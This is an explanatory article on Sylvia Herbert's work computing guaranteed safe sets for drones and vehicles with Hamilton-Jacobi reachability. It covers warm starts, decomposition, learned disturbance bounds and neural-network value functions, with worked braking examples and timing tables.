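# Sylvia Herbert's work on scalable learning of safety guarantees for autonomous systems

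## What does a guaranteed safe set promise, and why is it expensive to compute?

Sylvia Herbert, a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, works on safety guarantees for autonomous systems by developing ways to compute the states from which a drone, a car or another robot can always avoid failure. She finished her PhD at Berkeley in 2020 with the control theorist Claire Tomlin. According to UC San Diego's profile *Sylvia Herbert*, she now runs the university's Safe Autonomous Systems Lab.

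In *Safe Real-World Autonomy in Uncertain and Unstructured Environments*, a talk at Microsoft Research, Herbert describes her core focus as "efficient and safe decision-making in complex autonomous systems" under uncertainty about the environment and the people in it. One obstacle is that traditional methods have difficulty handling realistic models of robots, so engineers use simpler, less accurate ones. Another is that safety analyses rest on assumptions that "will often be wrong in practice", because no robot has complete information about its surroundings. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, updating the safety analysis of a simulated ten-dimensional quadcopter within minutes when the wind changed. Her later work uses neural networks for parts of the computation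 and then tries to correct their errors. When a robot learns something that an algorithm used to compute, which part of the guarantee still holds depends on what was guaranteed in the first place.

### The value function

The analysis describes the system at each moment by its *state* x, a list of numbers. The 2021 quadcopter has ten: three for position, three for velocity, two for pitch and roll, and two for how fast pitch and roll change. The *control* u is what the robot can choose, within the limits of its motors. The *disturbance* d represents forces missing from the model, such as wind, and the designer assumes a limit on it called the disturbance bound. The *constraint* specifies which states are permitted, for instance those inside the walls of a room and below a top speed. The model f gives the rate at which the state changes, dx/dt = f(x, u, d).

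Satisfying the constraint now is not enough for safety. A car ten centimetres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but no driver can save it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method that finds such doomed states by solving a differential equation backwards in time. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), usually the distance to the edge of the permitted region, positive inside and negative outside. The value function then gives each state the smallest margin the system will meet under the best control and the worst disturbance. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, a paper from Herbert's group, write it in this form:

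V(x, t) = min over d, max over u, min over s from t to 0, of ℓ(x(s))

The innermost minimum finds the smallest safety margin between the start time t and the end time 0. The control is chosen to make that margin as large as possible and the disturbance to make it as small as possible, so the calculation is a two-player game. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial that Herbert co-wrote (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the disturbance may respond instantly to the control but may not use knowledge of future controls. Real wind doesn't react to a drone's motors, but it could happen to be the worst wind within the bound for whatever control the drone applies, and a guarantee has to cover that case.

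Nobody can search through every possible pair of control and disturbance histories. The value function solves an equation that needs only local information, a variational inequality:

0 = min { ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) }, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

At time 0, the end of the period, the value equals the margin, and a solver works backward from there. The gradient ∇V lists the slopes of V in each direction of the state space. Its product with f, added to ∂V/∂t, is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. Neither expression in the braces may fall below zero, and at every state at least one of them equals zero. The first, ℓ − V, cannot be negative because V is the smallest margin over a period that includes the present. Where it equals zero, the margin is smallest now. Everywhere else, the smallest margin lies ahead, the second expression equals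 zero, and the value stays constant along the path as long as both players act optimally.

To guarantee safety without a time limit, the solver keeps stepping backward in time until V stops changing and the ∂V/∂t term drops out. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 then form the safe set. This is the largest control-invariant set inside the constraints, meaning that some permitted control can keep the system in it for ever. From a state with V(x) < 0, no control can rule out failure. (The 2021 paper uses the opposite sign, so zero or less means safe; everything below uses zero or more.) The gradient of V gives the safe control, which is the u that maximises ∇V · f against the worst d. This control increases the robot's safety margin as fast as its motors and the disturbance allow.

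### A vehicle in front of a wall

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. A vehicle is p metres from a wall and approaches it at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s², and a disturbance, perhaps a downhill slope that the model omits, can push it towards the wall with at most δ m/s². The margin is the distance p. The best control is full braking and the worst disturbance is a full push, which leaves a deceleration of 1 − δ and a stopping distance of v²/(2(1 − δ)). The value is the room left over when the vehicle has stopped:

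V(p, v) = p − v²/(2(1 − δ))

The slope of V with respect to speed, −v/(1 − δ), is negative, so the control that maximises ∇V · f is full braking, which reduces speed fastest. With full braking and a full push, the second expression of the inequality is −v + v = 0, as it should be while the vehicle is still moving.

At 2 m/s the vehicle needs 2 m to stop if δ is 0, 2.86 m if δ is 0.3 and 4 m if δ is 0.5. Suppose the engineer sets the bound at 0.3 but the true push is 0.5. Herbert and colleagues first used the same bound, 0.3 m/s², for a simulated quadcopter. Three metres from the wall, the computed value is +0.14 m, so the vehicle counts as safe. The true value is −1 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 1 m/s even with its brakes fully on. The same error affects every distance from 2.86 m up to 4 m. These are false-positive states, which are labelled safe although failure may be unavoidable.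 The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee depended on both the model and the bound, and the bound was too low.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) call this "the contingency of all guarantees upon the validity of the model" in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, whose framework the 2021 paper extends. They regard it as a fundamental limitation of any model-based analysis. They also encountered it in an experiment with a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan that the model did not include, they found that such a gust can drive the vehicle into the ground even under a robust safety policy.

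Widening the bound would fix this, but it also shrinks the safe set. At δ = 0.9 the vehicle needs 20 m to stop from 2 m/s, and at δ = 1 no distance is enough. An overly wide bound is conservative, meaning that it errs only by classifying safe states as unsafe. Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off between a small safe set, which leaves a learning robot little freedom, and a larger one whose guarantee may not apply to the real machine.

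### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safe set affects a robot's behavior only when a safety filter enforces it, by overriding the controller's commands or changing them as little as possible to keep the system in the set. In a *CSE DSI Machine Learning Seminar* in April 2025, Herbert called such filters attractive as a modular addition to an autonomous system, at a time when the main controller is often a black box. The filter can work without information about how that controller works, as long as it can determine which commands are safe in the current state.

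The simplest filter is a switch that lets every command through while V is positive and applies the safe control once V reaches zero. With δ = 0.3 and the vehicle arriving at 2 m/s, the filter does nothing at 3 m and applies full brakes at 2.86 m. Tonkens and colleagues observe that this kind of switching often leads to chattering or overly cautious behaviour.

A control barrier function gives a smoother result. The filter limits how fast this function, h, can decrease, usually by requiring dh/dt ≥ −γh for some positive constant γ, so the system never leaves the set where h ≥ 0. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the braking vehicle uses V as its barrier function with γ = 1 and δ = 0.3, the filter first requires braking at 5.71 m when the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s. If it is still travelling at that speed at 3.86 m, it must brake at 0.65 m/s²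 or more, and at 2.86 m it must brake fully. For many robots, finding the smallest correction that meets the condition is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve more than a hundred times a second.

The hard part is finding a valid h. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of constructing one, using a simulated five-dimensional car on a race track. One standard formula, which ignores the limits on the car's acceleration, had a false-safe rate of 25.5%, and its filter avoided collisions in 68 of 100 trials. The value function from a reachability computation avoided collisions in all 100.

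In *Blending Theory and Tools for the Safe Control of Robots via Safety Filters*, Herbert recalls that interviewers for faculty jobs repeatedly asked her how reachability compares with barrier functions, and that she and her students worked on the answer during her first couple of years as a professor. Roughly, barrier functions take little computation to enforce, but there is no general method for finding one. Reachability is a general method, but it requires a very large amount of computation.

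### What "safe" can mean

In the braking example, the guarantee is that no trajectory from the safe set fails, even in the worst case, provided the model is right and the disturbance stays within its bound. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), ranks safety constraints on three levels. Hard constraints of this sort are at the top, followed by constraints that hold with at least a stated probability, and then by constraints that a method only encourages, for example by penalising violations. Even the top level is conditional, since, according to the review, guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

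A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures and limits how many. The probability may apply to the disturbance bound, as when a robot estimates that bound from data, or to the starting state. Wang and colleagues describe a test for the second case. An engineer draws random starting states from a proposed safe set, simulates each one and counts the failures. If the count is low enough, then with a chosen confidence at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. For a seven-dimensional model racing car, they used a million starting states, two-second simulations and an ε of 1%, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of being misled by an unlucky sample. This is very strong evidence about the set as a whole, but it does not identify the unsafe states, which could all lie at the same bend in the track. The guarantee also no longer holds if the car meets conditions that the sampling left out.

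An empirical success rate is weaker still, and it isn't on Brunke and colleagues' scale because it is a measurement, not a requirement. A hundred trials without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 3%, and that figure applies only to conditions like those of the trials. A success rate also combines errors in the safe set with errors in the rest of the system. One of the barrier functions in the race-track comparison had a false-safe rate of only 2.35%, yet the car avoided collisions in just 73 trials. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was the smooth approximation they used to fit the function into the filter.

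### The cost of a grid

Most systems, unlike the braking vehicle, have no formula for V, so a solver computes its values on a grid of points covering the state space. The value at each point starts as the margin ℓ. At each backward step, the solver estimates the slopes from neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance, updates the value and caps it at ℓ, repeating this until the values settle. It has to cover the whole grid because each point's value depends on those around it.

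The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which engineers call the curse of dimensionality. Herbert and colleagues assumed 50 points per dimension and 0.001 seconds for each point to settle. On those figures:

| Dimensions | Grid points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 1.7 hours |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 6 months |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 1,200 years |
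| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3 million years |

Faster hardware shortens these times, but they still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A machine a thousand times faster would still need three thousand years for ten dimensions, and storing one eight-byte number per grid point would take about 780 petabytes. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six dimensions. Their five-dimensional car model needed a grid of 159 million points.

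Researchers often call the results of such computations "exact", meaning that the standard numerical schemes converge to the true solution of the equation as the grid spacing and time steps shrink towards zero. On any grid that a computer can hold, some error remains, and it can put a state close to the boundary on the wrong side. Halving the spacing reduces the error, but in ten dimensions it multiplies the number of points by 1,024. Numerical stability then requires time steps about half as long, which doubles the work again. Even a solution with no numerical error is only as accurate as the equation. For δ = 0.3, it places the boundary at 2.86 m regardless of the actual slope under the wheels.

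In the braking example, the value of every state in which the vehicle is moving depends on the bound δ, so changing δ changes the values across almost the entire grid. A drone that meets more wind than its designers assumed needs a new solution in flight.

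## How did the 2021 method update a safe set during flight?

A drone needs somewhere safe to fly while its computer works out a new safe set. The method Herbert and colleagues published in 2021 provides both the new set and a temporary refuge. The idea of the refuge came from earlier work. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, published by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues in 2014, combined reachability with a statistical model of the disturbance. Fisac and colleagues developed this into a general framework and tested it in flight on real quadrotors.

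### Learning inside the safe set

The framework puts the simplest safety filter, which overrides the controller at the edge of the safe set, around a controller that is still learning. Fisac and colleagues tested this with a controller whose parameters all started at zero, so a quadrotor that started in mid-air fell. At the edge of the safe set the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle stopped a short distance above the floor. The filter had to intervene repeatedly at first, but after about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed towards its target under the learned controller, and after a minute it was roughly following it. The interventions slowed the learning, because the algorithm needed data from its own commands. Herbert and colleagues chose an algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, that can also learn from the filter's commands.

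Meanwhile, the drone measures the disturbance by comparing its actual acceleration with the model's prediction. A Gaussian process turns these measurements into a new disturbance bound. This statistical model predicts the disturbance at each state, with an uncertainty interval that is narrower where the drone has collected more data. Fisac and colleagues used a 95% interval and Herbert and colleagues used a 99.7% interval, but these percentages apply to each state separately, not to the whole safe set.

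A bound learned from little data can be wrong. In a second flight, Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor computed a new safe set from its first ten seconds of measurements, but the set was too large. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the limits of the new bound, and the filter kept it away from the ground. With twenty seconds of data, the computer produced a third set, smaller than the second but larger than the cautious initial set.

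### Retreating to a smaller set

Until a new set is ready, the drone relies on a property of the old value function. For any level α of zero or more, the states with V ≥ α form a control-invariant set. Fisac and colleagues proved that the safe control keeps the system inside this set as long as the true disturbance stays within the assumed bound at states where V = α, even if it exceeds the bound everywhere else. The system moves continuously, so it cannot leave the set without reaching the surface V = α, where the safe control stops V from falling.

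In the braking example with a bound of δ = 0.3, suppose the push exceeds 0.3 only in the last metre before the wall. The original safe set is no longer valid, because a vehicle that brakes at the set's edge is still moving when it enters that metre. The smaller set V ≥ 1 m is still valid, since every state in it is at least a metre from the wall. With the smaller set, a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s must brake fully at 3.86 m from the wall, a metre earlier than before.

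Choosing α is harder. The proof requires the bound to hold on an entire surface, but the drone has measured the wind only along its path. Fisac and colleagues derived the probability that some suitable surface exists, but existing numerical methods could evaluate it efficiently for only about 25 points. In flight, they used a local check instead. The computer keeps updating the probability that the disturbance at the drone's current state lies within the bound, and the filter takes over if it falls below a threshold. The safe control then has at least the threshold probability of keeping V from decreasing at that moment, but the check does not guarantee safety afterward.

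The check was enough in the fan experiment, where it kept the quadrotor out of the airflow near the floor. Fisac and colleagues did not recompute the safe set during that flight, so the quadrotor had to avoid the area for the rest of the flight. Herbert and colleagues added this step, so the drone retreats, computes a safe set for the new wind and then returns to normal operation.

### Splitting the quadcopter into three parts

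Fisac and colleagues' model had only two dimensions, height and vertical speed, and their computer needed about two seconds to compute a new safe set. To update a safe set for a ten-dimensional quadcopter, Herbert and colleagues first used decomposition, which splits a system into smaller subsystems whose safe sets a solver can compute separately. Chen and Tomlin had shown in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) how to do this without losing accuracy when the subsystems do not interact. Chen, Herbert and colleagues extended the idea in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) to some systems whose subsystems do interact.

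Each subsystem must be self-contained, meaning that its rates of change depend only on its own state variables and on the inputs. Two subsystems may have variables in common. For example, a car driving at constant speed on a plane has three state variables, which are its x position, y position and heading. It splits into one subsystem with the x position and heading and another with the y position and heading. With 251 grid points per dimension, the direct computation for the full system took about 80 minutes, and the computations for the two subsystems took about 30 seconds.

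Near hover, where the tilt angles are small, the quadcopter's motion separates into three independent parts. Pitch controls motion along one horizontal axis, roll controls motion along the other, and thrust controls height. Each horizontal part has four dimensions (position, velocity, tilt angle and tilt rate), and the vertical part has two (height and vertical velocity). Instead of a full ten-dimensional grid, the solver needs 5.76 million points for each horizontal part and 10,000 for the vertical part. The quadcopter is safe exactly when all three parts are safe, so the split introduces no additional error.

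This can fail when subsystems share a control. Suppose the car has to stay inside a room and is heading diagonally into a corner, where a left turn would avoid one wall and a right turn the other. The state is safe for each subsystem alone, but no single steering command avoids both walls. When all constraints must hold at once, as they must here, Chen and colleagues recover the exact set only if the subsystems share neither controls nor disturbances. If they share a disturbance, the result is conservative, and if they share a control, the method does not apply.

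### Why a warm start is safe

A standard computation starts from the margin ℓ, but if the wind bound has changed only slightly, the old value function is probably a much better first guess. Until 2019, nobody had proved that a solver starting from such a guess would reach a safe answer unless it used a discount factor, which could make it very slow. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues gave two proofs in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019).

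Let k be the starting function. The solver still applies the constraints at every step, so it computes

V_k(x, t) = min over d, max over u, of min { lowest ℓ(x(s)) for s from t to 0, k(x(0)) }

The first theorem guarantees a conservative result for every k. The formula for V_k differs from that of the ordinary value function only in the extra term k(x(0)). Adding a term to a minimum cannot raise it, so V_k cannot exceed the ordinary value function computed over the same period. Once both have converged, every state that the warm-started function labels safe is therefore safe under the new assumptions.

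The result may still be far too cautious. If k is zero everywhere, its slope is zero too, so the rate of change in the equation is zero and the solver leaves the value at zero even for states with a large safety margin. In one test with a deliberately bad start, the solver classified every state as unsafe. But such failures were hard to produce. Even a starting function made from randomly placed circles led to the correct answer.

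By the second theorem, the result is exact if the starting function k is at or above the true value function everywhere. If the solver starts from the true function, it changes nothing, because that function already solves the equation. A higher start can only give an equal or higher result, so V_k never drops below the true function. By the first theorem, V_k cannot end up above it either, so the two are equal.

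A stronger disturbance can only reduce the true values, so when the wind bound grows, the old value function lies at or above the new one and the second theorem applies. When the bound shrinks, the old function lies at or below the new one, and only the first theorem applies.

An unfinished computation is dangerous in the case with the exact result, when the bound δ rises. Suppose δ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for the braking vehicle. At 2 m/s and 3.9 m from the wall, the vehicle used to be safe, but it now needs 4 m to stop. The solver must step back about 2.8 seconds from the old value function to make this state's value negative, compared with about 3.4 seconds from the bare distance to the wall. The warm start is faster, but until then the state still counts as safe in both computations. A drone in rising wind therefore has to wait for convergence. If the bound shrinks, every intermediate result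 is conservative, so the drone can use the latest one at any time.

In practice, convergence means that the solver stops when its values hardly change from one step to the next. If they are approaching the true values from above, stopping early leaves them slightly too high, which is the unsafe direction. In a ten-dimensional test with a growing wind bound and a heavier drone, Herbert and colleagues reported errors of up to 0.189 in the two larger parts, although the theorem guarantees an exact result in the limit.

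The effect of a warm start on computation time varied widely. For a simple two-dimensional vehicle, it cut the computation from 21.4 to 7.7 seconds when the disturbance bound grew. When the bound shrank, a warm start was slower than starting afresh, taking 11.7 seconds instead of 6.0. For the quadcopter, a warm start cut the computation from 3.65 to 2.8 hours in the test with more wind and made little difference in a test with less.

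A bound learned from measurements may widen in one place, narrow in another and shift in a third. In the 2021 simulations, the original bound was ±0.3 m/s², and a fan then accelerated the drone upwards at an average of up to 3 m/s². The new interval near the ground has a different centre and need not contain the old one. For such updates, the general guarantee is the conservative one.

### Coarse grids and the time they save

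The first theorem also allows the solver to start from a rough approximation, which Herbert and colleagues used in 2021 for their third acceleration. The solver first runs to convergence on a coarse grid, using an estimate of the slopes that takes little compute, and the result becomes the starting function on a fine grid. In four dimensions, a grid with half as many points per dimension and time steps twice as long needs about one thirty-second of the work to cover the same period. The coarse grid captures the large changes in the safe set, and the fine grid corrects the details. Coarse-grid errors can go in either direction, so the coarse solution may lie below the true one in places, and the theory again guarantees a conservative result but not an exact one.

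Herbert and colleagues timed each combination on a 2015 laptop, first for the initial safe set and then for an update after a change in wind:

| Computation | Decomposition only | With warm start | With warm start and coarse grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, first 4D part | 5,797 s | 5,797 s | 143.6 s |
| Initial, second 4D part | 5,645 s | 5,645 s | 145.6 s |
| Initial, 2D part | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
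| Update, first 4D part | 5,752 s | 659.4 s | 42.3 s |
| Update, second 4D part | 5,535 s | 667.3 s | 80.3 s |
| Update, 2D part | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Update, total | 11,288 s | 1,327 s | 123 s |

The update time fell from just over three hours to 22 minutes and then to two minutes, or to 80 seconds if the three parts run in parallel. For the initial computation, the paper gives a total of 9,656 seconds with decomposition alone, but its rows add up to about 11,444 seconds. All three techniques together took 290.6 seconds, so the improvement is slightly larger with the correct sum.

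The warm start made this update 8.5 times faster, a much larger speedup than in the ten-dimensional tests of 2019. The timings come from one change in the wind, and the speedup could be larger or smaller for another. Decomposition matters most, because without it the computation would take millions of years. But it doesn't work for many robots, such as robot arms, where the movement of each joint affects the others.

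In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai avoided grids because they considered grid-based updates intractable for such systems. They trained a safety controller in simulation for a range of physical parameters, such as the masses of an arm's links. During operation, the computer simulates this controller from the robot's current state with its latest parameter estimates, and treats the state as safe if the predicted margin stays large enough. The method worked in simulation for an eight-dimensional quadrotor and a three-link arm. However, the prediction covers only the parameter values that the computer tries, whereas a reachability computation covers the worst disturbance within the bound.

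### Two simulated flights

Herbert and colleagues first repeated Fisac and colleagues' vertical flight in a simulator for the Crazyflie, a small research quadcopter. The drone had to stay between 0.35 m and 2.8 m above the ground while it learned to follow a target moving up and down. After about 15 minutes it followed the target reasonably well. Noise in the disturbance measurements occasionally made the safe set shrink even though the wind had not changed.

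The researchers then switched on the simulated fan. The measured disturbance fell outside the Gaussian process's interval, and the drone retreated to a smaller set. Updating the safe set took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for the original method. In periods without a shift in the wind, updates took 0.13 seconds on average, compared with 2.60. The faster update did little to shorten the drone's wait after the fan came on, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time. Once the update finished, the drone could fly low again, since the wind was pushing it away from the ground.

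The drone, modeled in ten dimensions, flew a figure of eight in a simulated room. A conventional feedback controller steered it, so only the safety analysis involved learning in this test. When wind started blowing in one corner, the drone retreated to a smaller safe set and stayed there until the updated set was ready. Updates took an average of 206.6 seconds, compared with 123 seconds in the separate timing test. Herbert and colleagues had expected updates to slow down somewhat when the same computer also ran the simulator and other tasks.

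For those three and a half minutes, the drone's safety depends on the old value function and on a level surface where the old bound still holds. For a two-dimensional system, that surface is a curve, and a vehicle that keeps moving up and down can sample much of it. For a ten-dimensional system, the surface is nine-dimensional, so a single flight path covers almost none of it.

The simulator reproduced the other software tasks of a real flight, including state estimation, but it supplied the drone's position accurately, as a motion-capture system would. Herbert and colleagues did not test the method on hardware in 2021; tests of related methods on real vehicles came later.

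### Wind that varies across the room

The paper leaves open whether the decomposition was exact for the ten-dimensional flight. Exactness requires that the wind acting on each part depend only on that part's own state. But the simulated wind blew in one corner of the room, so its strength at a given x position also depended on the y position. A bound that varied with the wind across the room would couple the parts again. Chen and colleagues' results on disturbances do not resolve this, because they assume the same limits at every state.

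The separate computations remain valid if the bound for each part covers the worst wind over all values of the other coordinates. For the x part, the bound near one wall would then have to allow for the corner's wind along the entire wall, even where the air is still. This could be very conservative. The drone's commanded tilt is limited to 14°, which in the model gives a sustained sideways acceleration of about 2.4 m/s², while the average wind reached 3.9 m/s² at the edge of the room. If most of that wind was horizontal, this bound could rule out hovering anywhere along the wall.

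Herbert and colleagues write that the Gaussian process estimates the bound across the state space, but they do not explain how they divided the bound among the three parts. If the model for the x part used only that part's variables, measurements from the windy corner and from still air further along the wall would look like conflicting readings of the same quantity, and the estimate would fall somewhere between them. Whether the interval included the wind in the corner would depend on how much of the disagreement the model treated as noise. If the interval was too narrow, the updated safe set would contain false-positive states in the corner, where the wind was strongest.

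## What is lost when the disturbance bound or the value function is learned?

A robot can learn the disturbance bound, as the drone did in 2021, or the value function itself. If it learns the bound, the solver still solves the equation correctly, but the bound may not match the actual wind. Learning the value function can introduce errors into the solution even when the wind bound is right.

### Confidence at one state and at all states

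Herbert and colleagues' 99.7% interval extends three standard deviations either side of the Gaussian process's prediction. If the statistical model is right, the disturbance at any one chosen state has a 99.7% chance of lying inside the interval. But a safe set needs the bound to hold everywhere along its edge at once. If the errors at 1,000 states were independent, the chance that all 1,000 intervals were correct would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. In practice the errors are correlated, since a model that underestimates the wind at one point probably underestimates it ten centimetres away too. For Gaussian errors, correlation can only raise the joint probability, so the true figure lies between 5% and 99.7%, but the intervals alone do not determine where.

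The 99.7% also depends on the kernel, a function that specifies how closely the disturbances at two states are related. Suppose the drone has measured the wind once, without noise, and uses a common kernel (the squared exponential) with a prior standard deviation of 1 m/s². Half a metre away, the interval is ±1.41 m/s² if the kernel's length scale is 1 m and ±0.74 m/s² if it is 2 m. The second interval is narrower only because the designer assumed that the wind varies more gradually from place to place, which is a bad assumption at the edge of a fan's airflow.

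With fixed kernel settings, surprising measurements do not widen the interval either, because its width depends on where the drone took measurements, not on the values it measured. Refitting the settings to the data helps, but the fit can also be wrong. The usual noise model also assumes that measurement errors are independent, but a gust can push many successive measurements the same way.

### A bound that holds everywhere at once

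Herbert's later work includes a joint guarantee. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, consider systems of the form dx/dt = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u). The matrix A and vector b are known. The unknown function f is a disturbance that varies with the state, and the unknown function g is the strength with which the control acts. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the errors in both predictions stay within their bounds at every state of a bounded region simultaneously. For f, the bound is

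|prediction(x) − f(x)| ≤ m · max{σ(x), σ₀}, where m² = 8 ln[(2/ρ) · ∏ (√n · wⱼ/(2τ) + 1)]

Here σ(x) is the Gaussian process's standard deviation, σ₀ is a floor the designer chooses, n is the number of dimensions and wⱼ is the region's width in dimension j. The distance τ is σ₀ divided by the sum of the steepness limits for the unknown function, the prediction and the standard deviation. The product is the number of points in a grid fine enough that every state lies within τ of a grid point. The proof covers all the grid points together and uses the steepness limits to cover the states between them.

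This requires a wider interval. For a region one unit wide in each dimension, with τ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.003, the multiplier m is about 11 in two dimensions and 21 in ten, compared with 3 for the pointwise interval. A safe set computed with the wider interval would be much smaller.

The lemma still depends on the kernel, because it assumes that f and g are random draws from the Gaussian process the designer chose. It also requires independent Gaussian noise and known limits on how steep f and g are, and the safety proof built on it assumes exact measurements of the state. Each update produces a new model that needs its own bound, so Lederer and colleagues guarantee safety over N updates with probability 1 − Nρ. At ρ = 0.003, the guaranteed probability is about 90% after 33 updates, and there is no guarantee after 334. The designer can avoid this decline by reducing ρ with every update, but then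 the interval keeps widening.

This makes it worthwhile to update the model rarely. In event-triggered learning, the controller collects data only when the model is about to become too uncertain for the safety filter. The trigger compares the predicted strength of the control, g, with its error bound. If the error could be as large as the prediction, the filter could not determine whether a command helps or harms. Shortly before that point, the controller applies a command in a direction that the control barrier function permits and adds the measurement to the model. The command must be large enough to be informative, since a measurement with zero control contains no information about g.

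Lederer and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The method needs a barrier function in advance, for the system with f = 0 and g = 1, so it doesn't replace the 2021 computation. The unknown force must also act through the same channel as the control. This condition fits a quadcopter's vertical motion, where wind and thrust both change the vertical velocity, but it doesn't directly fit the horizontal motion, where the wind changes the velocity and the motors change the tilt.

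### Training a network on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach, published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training requires no solved examples. It samples random states and times, calculates the slopes of the network's output there, and inserts them into the variational inequality. The result should be zero, and any difference from zero is called the residual. Training adjusts the network to reduce the residual's average size. Later versions write the value as ℓ(x) plus the remaining time multiplied by the network's output, so it automatically equals the margin at the end time. Training starts near the end time and gradually extends backward, because earlier values depend on later ones.

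In theory, as Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, point out, the network recovers the exact solution as the residual goes to zero. A small average residual is a much weaker condition. Take the braking vehicle with δ = 0.3, and suppose that it can also accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and that its speed never exceeds 1.41 m/s. The true value function is p − v²/1.4. The following function also satisfies the converged equation, at every speed except exactly 1 m/s:

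V = p − v²/1.4 for v ≤ 1, and V = p − (2 − v²)/1.4 for v > 1

At 1.41 m/s it gives V = p, so the vehicle counts as safe at any distance from the wall, although the vehicle needs 1.43 m to stop. Above 1 m/s, the slope with respect to speed is positive, so the control that maximises ∇V · f is full acceleration towards the wall. This mistake does not violate the equation, because the best achievable rate of change depends on the size of the slope, not its sign.

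The only trace of the error is a kink at 1 m/s. An extra condition on kinks excludes such functions, and the function that satisfies it is called the viscosity solution. Standard grid schemes converge to this solution. A smooth network would round the kink off. If the rounded part is 0.01 m/s wide, the residual reaches 1 m/s in the middle of it, but the average residual over all speeds is only about 0.004 m/s. Narrowing the rounded part reduces the average further without correcting the error. The time-dependent equation also has false solutions of this kind, so a small average residual does not bound the error at the safe set's edge or in the gradient.

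Feng and colleagues found such failures when they trained DeepReach on a drone moving vertically between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart, a problem small enough to check on a grid. The network's safe set was far too large, and its mean squared error was 7.81. For a seven-dimensional model racing car, the network's value stayed at ℓ, so it effectively classified every state on the track as safe.

To fix this, they supplied some approximate answers from model predictive control, which plans by simulating possible control sequences over a short future. For the drone, the computer took 300 starting states, tried 100 control sequences in each of ten rounds and recorded the best margin it found. Training on these margins as well as on the residual reduced the mean squared error to 0.009. Training on the margins alone was not enough, since a network trained on about ten million of them had an error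 of 0.41.

### Which way the errors fall

A warm start can make the result too cautious, but never too optimistic once the solver has converged. A residual-trained network can err in either direction. Under certain conditions, Herbert's earliest work on learned reachability erred only toward caution, because it learned the control instead of the value function.

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that for many vehicles the best control is always at one of its limits, such as full left or full right. A small neural network therefore only has to choose between two limits for each control input. Working backward in time, the program simulates both options from sampled states, using the networks it has already trained for later times. It labels each state with the better option and trains the next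 network on these labels. The value of a state is the margin from simulating the learned controller from that state.

A learned controller can do no better than the best one, so this margin cannot exceed the true value. This holds only if there is no disturbance or the worst disturbance is known. If the disturbance is also learned, it may be weaker than the worst one and make the controller look better than it is, so the guarantee is lost. For a four-dimensional vehicle without disturbances, the method produced a conservative set in 30 minutes, compared with three days on a grid. Rubies-Royo and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor with a controller computed for a seven-dimensional model. The quadrotor stayed well within the computed limit on how far it could stray from its planned path, but that limit was not a rigorous guarantee because the controller had been trained against a learned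 disturbance.

Herbert's group later returned to learning the value function, for systems with more dimensions. *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games* (Sharpless, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simplified linear model of the system, whose value function is much easier to compute. In one version, the network first learns to match the linear solution and its slopes, and training then gives more weight to reducing the residual of the true equation. In another, the network takes an extra input that varies the dynamics continuously from the linear model to the true one.

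They tested both on a 50-dimensional game against an opponent, designed so that the true solution is the sum of 49 two-dimensional ones. In a 2024 draft, Sharpless and colleagues report that the version with shifting weights trained nearly 20 times faster than DeepReach, while the version with the additional input was the most accurate. They also trained networks for a ten-dimensional quadrotor flying towards a cylindrical obstacle. The distance to a cylinder depends on both horizontal coordinates together, so the three-part split of 2021 would not apply. The errors below are from simulated flights, before any correction:

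| Method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 1.864% | 0.005% | 2.5 h |
| Shifting weights | 0.725% | 0.049% | 0.5 h |
| Shifting weights, adaptive | 0.234% | 0.326% | 0.8 h |
| Additional input | 0.908% | 0.041% | 4.5 h |

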